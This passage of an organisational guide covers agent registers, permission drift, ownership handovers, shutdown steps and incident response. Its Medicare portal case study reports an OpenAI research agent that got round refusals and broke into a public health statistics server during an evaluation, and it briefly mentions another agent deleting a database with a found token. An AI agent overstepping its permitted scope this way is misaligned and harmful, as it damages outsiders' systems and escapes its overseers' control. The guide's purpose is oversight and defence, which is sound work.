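| New data source | It may add sensitive records, or text that outsiders can write | Whether the agent now has private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out |
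| New model | It may find uses for existing access that the old model missed | How the agent behaves when a system refuses a request |
| New instruction | It may remove an approval step or start using a dormant permission | The autonomy recorded for each action |
| New sub-agent | It brings its own tools and credentials | The two agents together |
| New use | People may rely on the output for a more serious decision | The purpose, the owner and the legal status |
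| New user of the output | Software may act on it without a person deciding | Where the output goes |

A new model or instruction usually leaves an agent's tier unchanged because its access stays the same, but the agent may still need tighter controls. A vendor may also replace the model without the customer noticing, so the contract should require the vendor to report the change.

Engineers will sometimes forget to report a change. If the gateway refuses any tool or credential that the register doesn't list, they can't use it until somebody has updated the entry. Checking the change can take five minutes if it adds no new kind of action.

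### Permission drift

Permission drift occurs when an agent's effective permissions gradually diverge from its recorded ones. Suppose a hotel group's agent reads the week's bookings and shows a manager how much clean linen the hotels will need from an outside laundry. The agent can't change anything, so the register lists it as read-only.

| Month | Change | Who made it | Actual tier afterwards |
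|---|---|---|---|
| March | The agent saves its forecast in a shared spreadsheet, so the manager no longer has to copy it | IT help desk | Read-write |
| May | The laundry's website fills in an order from the spreadsheet, and a clerk presses "submit" | Purchasing team | Read-write |
| August | The clerk goes on holiday and sets the website to submit orders automatically | The clerk | Transactional |

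The agent can now place orders because three people each fixed a small inconvenience. None of them decided that it should have that ability, and nobody changed the agent itself in May or August. If it now counts a cancelled 300-room conference as a live booking, the hotel will owe the laundry for 300 rooms' worth of linen.

Software can catch some of this. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* advises IT departments to detect "configuration drift" from approved settings, through automation or continuous security assessments. The advice isn't specific to agents, but the same method works for permissions. If R is the set of actions in the register and E is the agent's effective permissions, then

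drift = E − R

meaning every action the agent can take that the register doesn't list. The software can calculate this each night from the permission lists. If an unlisted action belongs to a higher tier than the recorded one, it should block that action and alert the owner.

At the hotel group, this comparison would reveal the March change, because the agent's login gained permission to write. It would miss the other two, which happened in the laundry's website. To find those, someone must trace the agent's output until it reaches a person who makes a decision. Doing this twice a year for each agent is probably enough if anyone who connects software to an agent's output must tell the agent's owner.

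### When an owner leaves or has too much to do

The handover should start when the owner gives notice or accepts another job, while there is still time to explain the agent to somebody else. It can end in one of three ways:

| Outcome | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A suitable person accepts in writing | The new owner reads the entry, confirms the permissions, and stops and restarts the agent before the old owner goes |
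| Suspension | Nobody has accepted by the owner's last day | The agent's credentials stop working, but the company keeps its memory and logs |
| Retirement | Nobody needs the work, or the agent has been suspended for 30 days | The company shuts the agent down permanently |

When an agent's owner leaves, the company should suspend the agent by default. Automatically making the owner's manager the new owner would keep an owner listed for every agent, but a director might end up owning 40 agents she had never heard of. The manager should take over automatically only where stopping the agent would be dangerous, and then for no more than 30 days.

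An owner can exceed a workload limit without taking on any new agents. Under the illustrative hours used earlier, an owner with 12 hours a month could look after 12 read-only agents. If one of them drifts into the transactional tier, it needs eight hours instead of one, and the total rises to 19 hours. The owner might get 30 days to hand some agents over. Until then, she shouldn't accept more agents or raise any limits. She can suspend the newly transactional agent immediately.

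### How agents become orphaned

An orphaned agent is one that still runs with valid access but has no current owner. Many probably start when an employee resigns. For example, an employee builds an agent that uses her own login, and IT closes the account when she leaves. The agent's report then stops arriving, a colleague complains, and IT reopens the account to get the report back, which leaves the agent running under a login that belongs to no current employee.

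An agent can also lose its owner when a pilot project ends but its scheduled jobs continue, or when a reorganisation abolishes the role listed as its owner in the register. A sub-agent may keep running after the agent that created it has stopped.

Without a handover procedure, the number of agents with no owner grows quickly. In a hypothetical organisation with 200 agents, where 20% of owners leave or change jobs each year, 40 agents would lose their owner in the first year. After two years, 200 × (1 − 0.8²) = 72 agents would have lost theirs. Actual staff turnover varies a lot between organisations.

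The result of a survey on unowned agents depends heavily on whether it reports the share of companies or the share of agents. Suppose 100 companies have 50 agents each, and 60 of the companies have exactly one unowned agent. A security vendor could truthfully announce that 60% of companies have unowned agents, although only 60 of the 5,000 agents, or 1.2%, have no owner. The SANS Institute survey that Zeltser cites covered policies on generative AI in security work, not unowned agents, so an organisation has to compare its agents with its current staff list to find its own rate.

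### Monitoring and shutdown under the Australian addendum

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* covers both monitoring and shutdown for Australia's federal agencies. It describes itself as best-practice guidance, though many of its criteria use the word "must". In announcing it on 4 June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) stressed that authorised staff should be able to watch a system in real time and pause or stop it.

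The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum statements monitor* requires agencies to continuously monitor individual agents and the system as a whole. Suggested checks include whether an agent stays within its permitted scope, whether its goals have drifted, what can be learned from its failed tool calls, and whether anyone has changed its authorisations. Checking authorisations would help to detect permission drift, but it is only listed among the things monitoring "may include", so an agency could arguably comply without doing it.

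The Digital Transformation Agency also recommends a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running, along with their versions, costs and compliance. Comparing it with the register would reveal unregistered agents, but only those running on systems the control tower monitors.

The Digital Transformation Agency warns that delay in shutting down an agent can lead to lingering access and unintended activity. Its *Agentic AI addendum statements decommission* requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes, decommission its data or memory, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources that only that agent used.

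That criterion doesn't mention credentials, although they are the most dangerous thing to leave behind. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a token it found in an unrelated file. Removing an agent's logs also needs care, because investigators may want them later. A safer order would be:

1. Stop the agent, its sub-agents and its scheduled jobs.
2. Revoke every key, token, saved password and group membership in the system that issued it. Deleting the agent's own copy isn't enough.
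3. Disconnect its tools and any software that acts on its output.
4. Save the records the organisation has to keep, then delete the agent's memory, including copies. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends setting retention periods and purge methods in advance.
5. Move the logs to an archive with a deletion date.
6. Try one of the old credentials and confirm that it fails.
7. Mark the register entry as retired, but keep it.

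### What to do after an incident

People responding to an incident need to act quickly and preserve evidence, and these goals can conflict. The Digital Transformation Agency notes that an agent's working state, which can include its instructions and pending tool calls, clears when the task ends. If an engineer closes the program in a hurry, an investigator may never learn what the agent was about to do. The procedure below is meant to stop the agent while preserving that state.

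1. **Stop the agent.** Pause it and everything it directs, and copy its working state before closing it. If it won't pause at once, go straight to the next step.
2. **Revoke its access.** Withdraw its credentials everywhere, and replace any other key it may have seen.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Turn off automatic deletion and copy the records to a place that neither the agent nor its engineers can edit.
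4. **Notify those affected.** Tell them what happened, when, and what remains uncertain. Telephone someone who can act, and send updates as the facts emerge.
5. **Reclassify the agent.** Add whatever it did to its effective permissions, even if nobody thought it possible. The owner should allow a restart only once the controls fit the new tier.

The notice in step 4 should have a deadline, such as 24 hours after anyone confirms that the agent touched an outsider's system. Without a deadline, people will always have a reasonable argument for waiting until the investigation has found more.

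### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the agent a research question about medical spending during an evaluation. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

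It then got the Medicare server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September, he also said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

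The portal stayed online for about 88 days after the breach because of three separate delays. During that time, anyone else who found the fault could have exploited it.

| Delay | Dates, Australian time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI had documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Before OpenAI told the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Before Services Australia, which runs Medicare, took the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | About 5½ days |

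The breach happened on 18 June, US time. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of old runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m., and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. After confirming the fault, they rated the incident's impact "low". The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email.

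OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

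The "low" rating reasonably described the harm, since the portal held mostly aggregate statistics, but it is a poor guide to the agent's tier. A research agent would normally look read-only, yet this one wrote a file to someone else's server. Its effective permissions depended partly on flaws in the websites it could reach, which no list of its tools would have shown. A capable agent with open web access and reduced safeguards therefore shouldn't count as read-only unless something outside the model stops it from sending harmful requests.

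### What a named owner could have changed

If one person at OpenAI had owned this agent, with the power to change its limits and stop it, that person could probably have made the first delay much shorter. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese said that the agent had met clear refusals and found a way around them. An owner could have required an alarm after repeated refusals, and asked why a spending question needed an agent with fewer safeguards and access to the open web.

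The owner couldn't have done this by reading records, so the alarm had to be in place before the run started. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said its review of possible incidents covered about 50 petabytes of data and used around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, as Information Age reports. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring of models during tests, and that this let it tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case and OpenAI's own account.

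An owner would most clearly have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. An owner required to notify outsiders within a day would have had to contact someone in August, even with questions still open.

No owner at OpenAI could have repaired the portal or made Services Australia read its inbox sooner. Services Australia had its own named official, who oversees the agency's high-risk uses of AI and its compliance with government policy (Services Australia, *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, 2025), but OpenAI's agent wasn't one of those uses.

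Official advice on naming an executive leaves a similar gap. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends making one executive accountable for risks from malicious people using AI and from the organisation's own AI. The Medicare breach falls into neither category, because the agent belonged to another company that, by its own account, meant no harm. An organisation that follows the advice should also make the executive accountable for risks from other people's agents, and give that executive a security contact that someone monitors at night.

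In November the Australian government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review commissioned after the Medicare breach. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting deadlines and don't yet create a duty.

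### Measuring the whole scheme

Four measures can show whether the register and the owners in it are still reliable. The targets are illustrative.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents registered | Registered running agents ÷ estimated running agents | 95% |
| Permission mismatch | Share of a random sample with at least one unrecorded action | Under 5%, and none in the wrong tier |
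| Time to revoke access | From the order to the moment the last system refuses the agent | 5 minutes for transactional agents |
| Age of owner confirmation | Days since the owner last checked the entry | 30 days for transactional agents, 180 for read-only ones |

The first measure is the hardest, because nobody can count agents they haven't found. Two separate searches help. If a scan of credentials finds n₁ agents, a search of AI bills finds n₂, and m agents appear in both, then

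estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose the scan finds 80 agents and the bills reveal 60, with 48 in both. Together, the searches have found 92 different agents, but the estimated total is 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100. If 72 of the 92 are in the register, it covers 78% of the agents found but only about 72% of the estimated total. The estimate assumes that an agent missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. But both may miss an agent run on a personal account, so the true total is probably higher.

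When the company reports permission mismatches, it should count agents in the wrong tier separately. Suppose 10 agents in a sample of 40 can each take an action missing from the company's records. Most of these gaps may be trivial, such as access to one more folder. But if three of the ten agents are in the wrong tier, they are running without the controls the company thinks they have.

Revocation times should come from drills, including one at a weekend, and the slowest result matters more than the average. If nine systems block the agent within a minute and the tenth takes two hours, the average is about 13 minutes. But an agent that makes 20 changes a minute could make 2,400 in the tenth system before it loses access.

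The last measure is easy to satisfy without checking anything, because an owner can confirm 12 entries in a minute by clicking "yes" to all of them. The form should instead leave the tier blank and ask the owner to name the most consequential action the agent can take. A wrong answer is a reason to inspect the agent's access that day and to ask whether the owner still has time for the agent.
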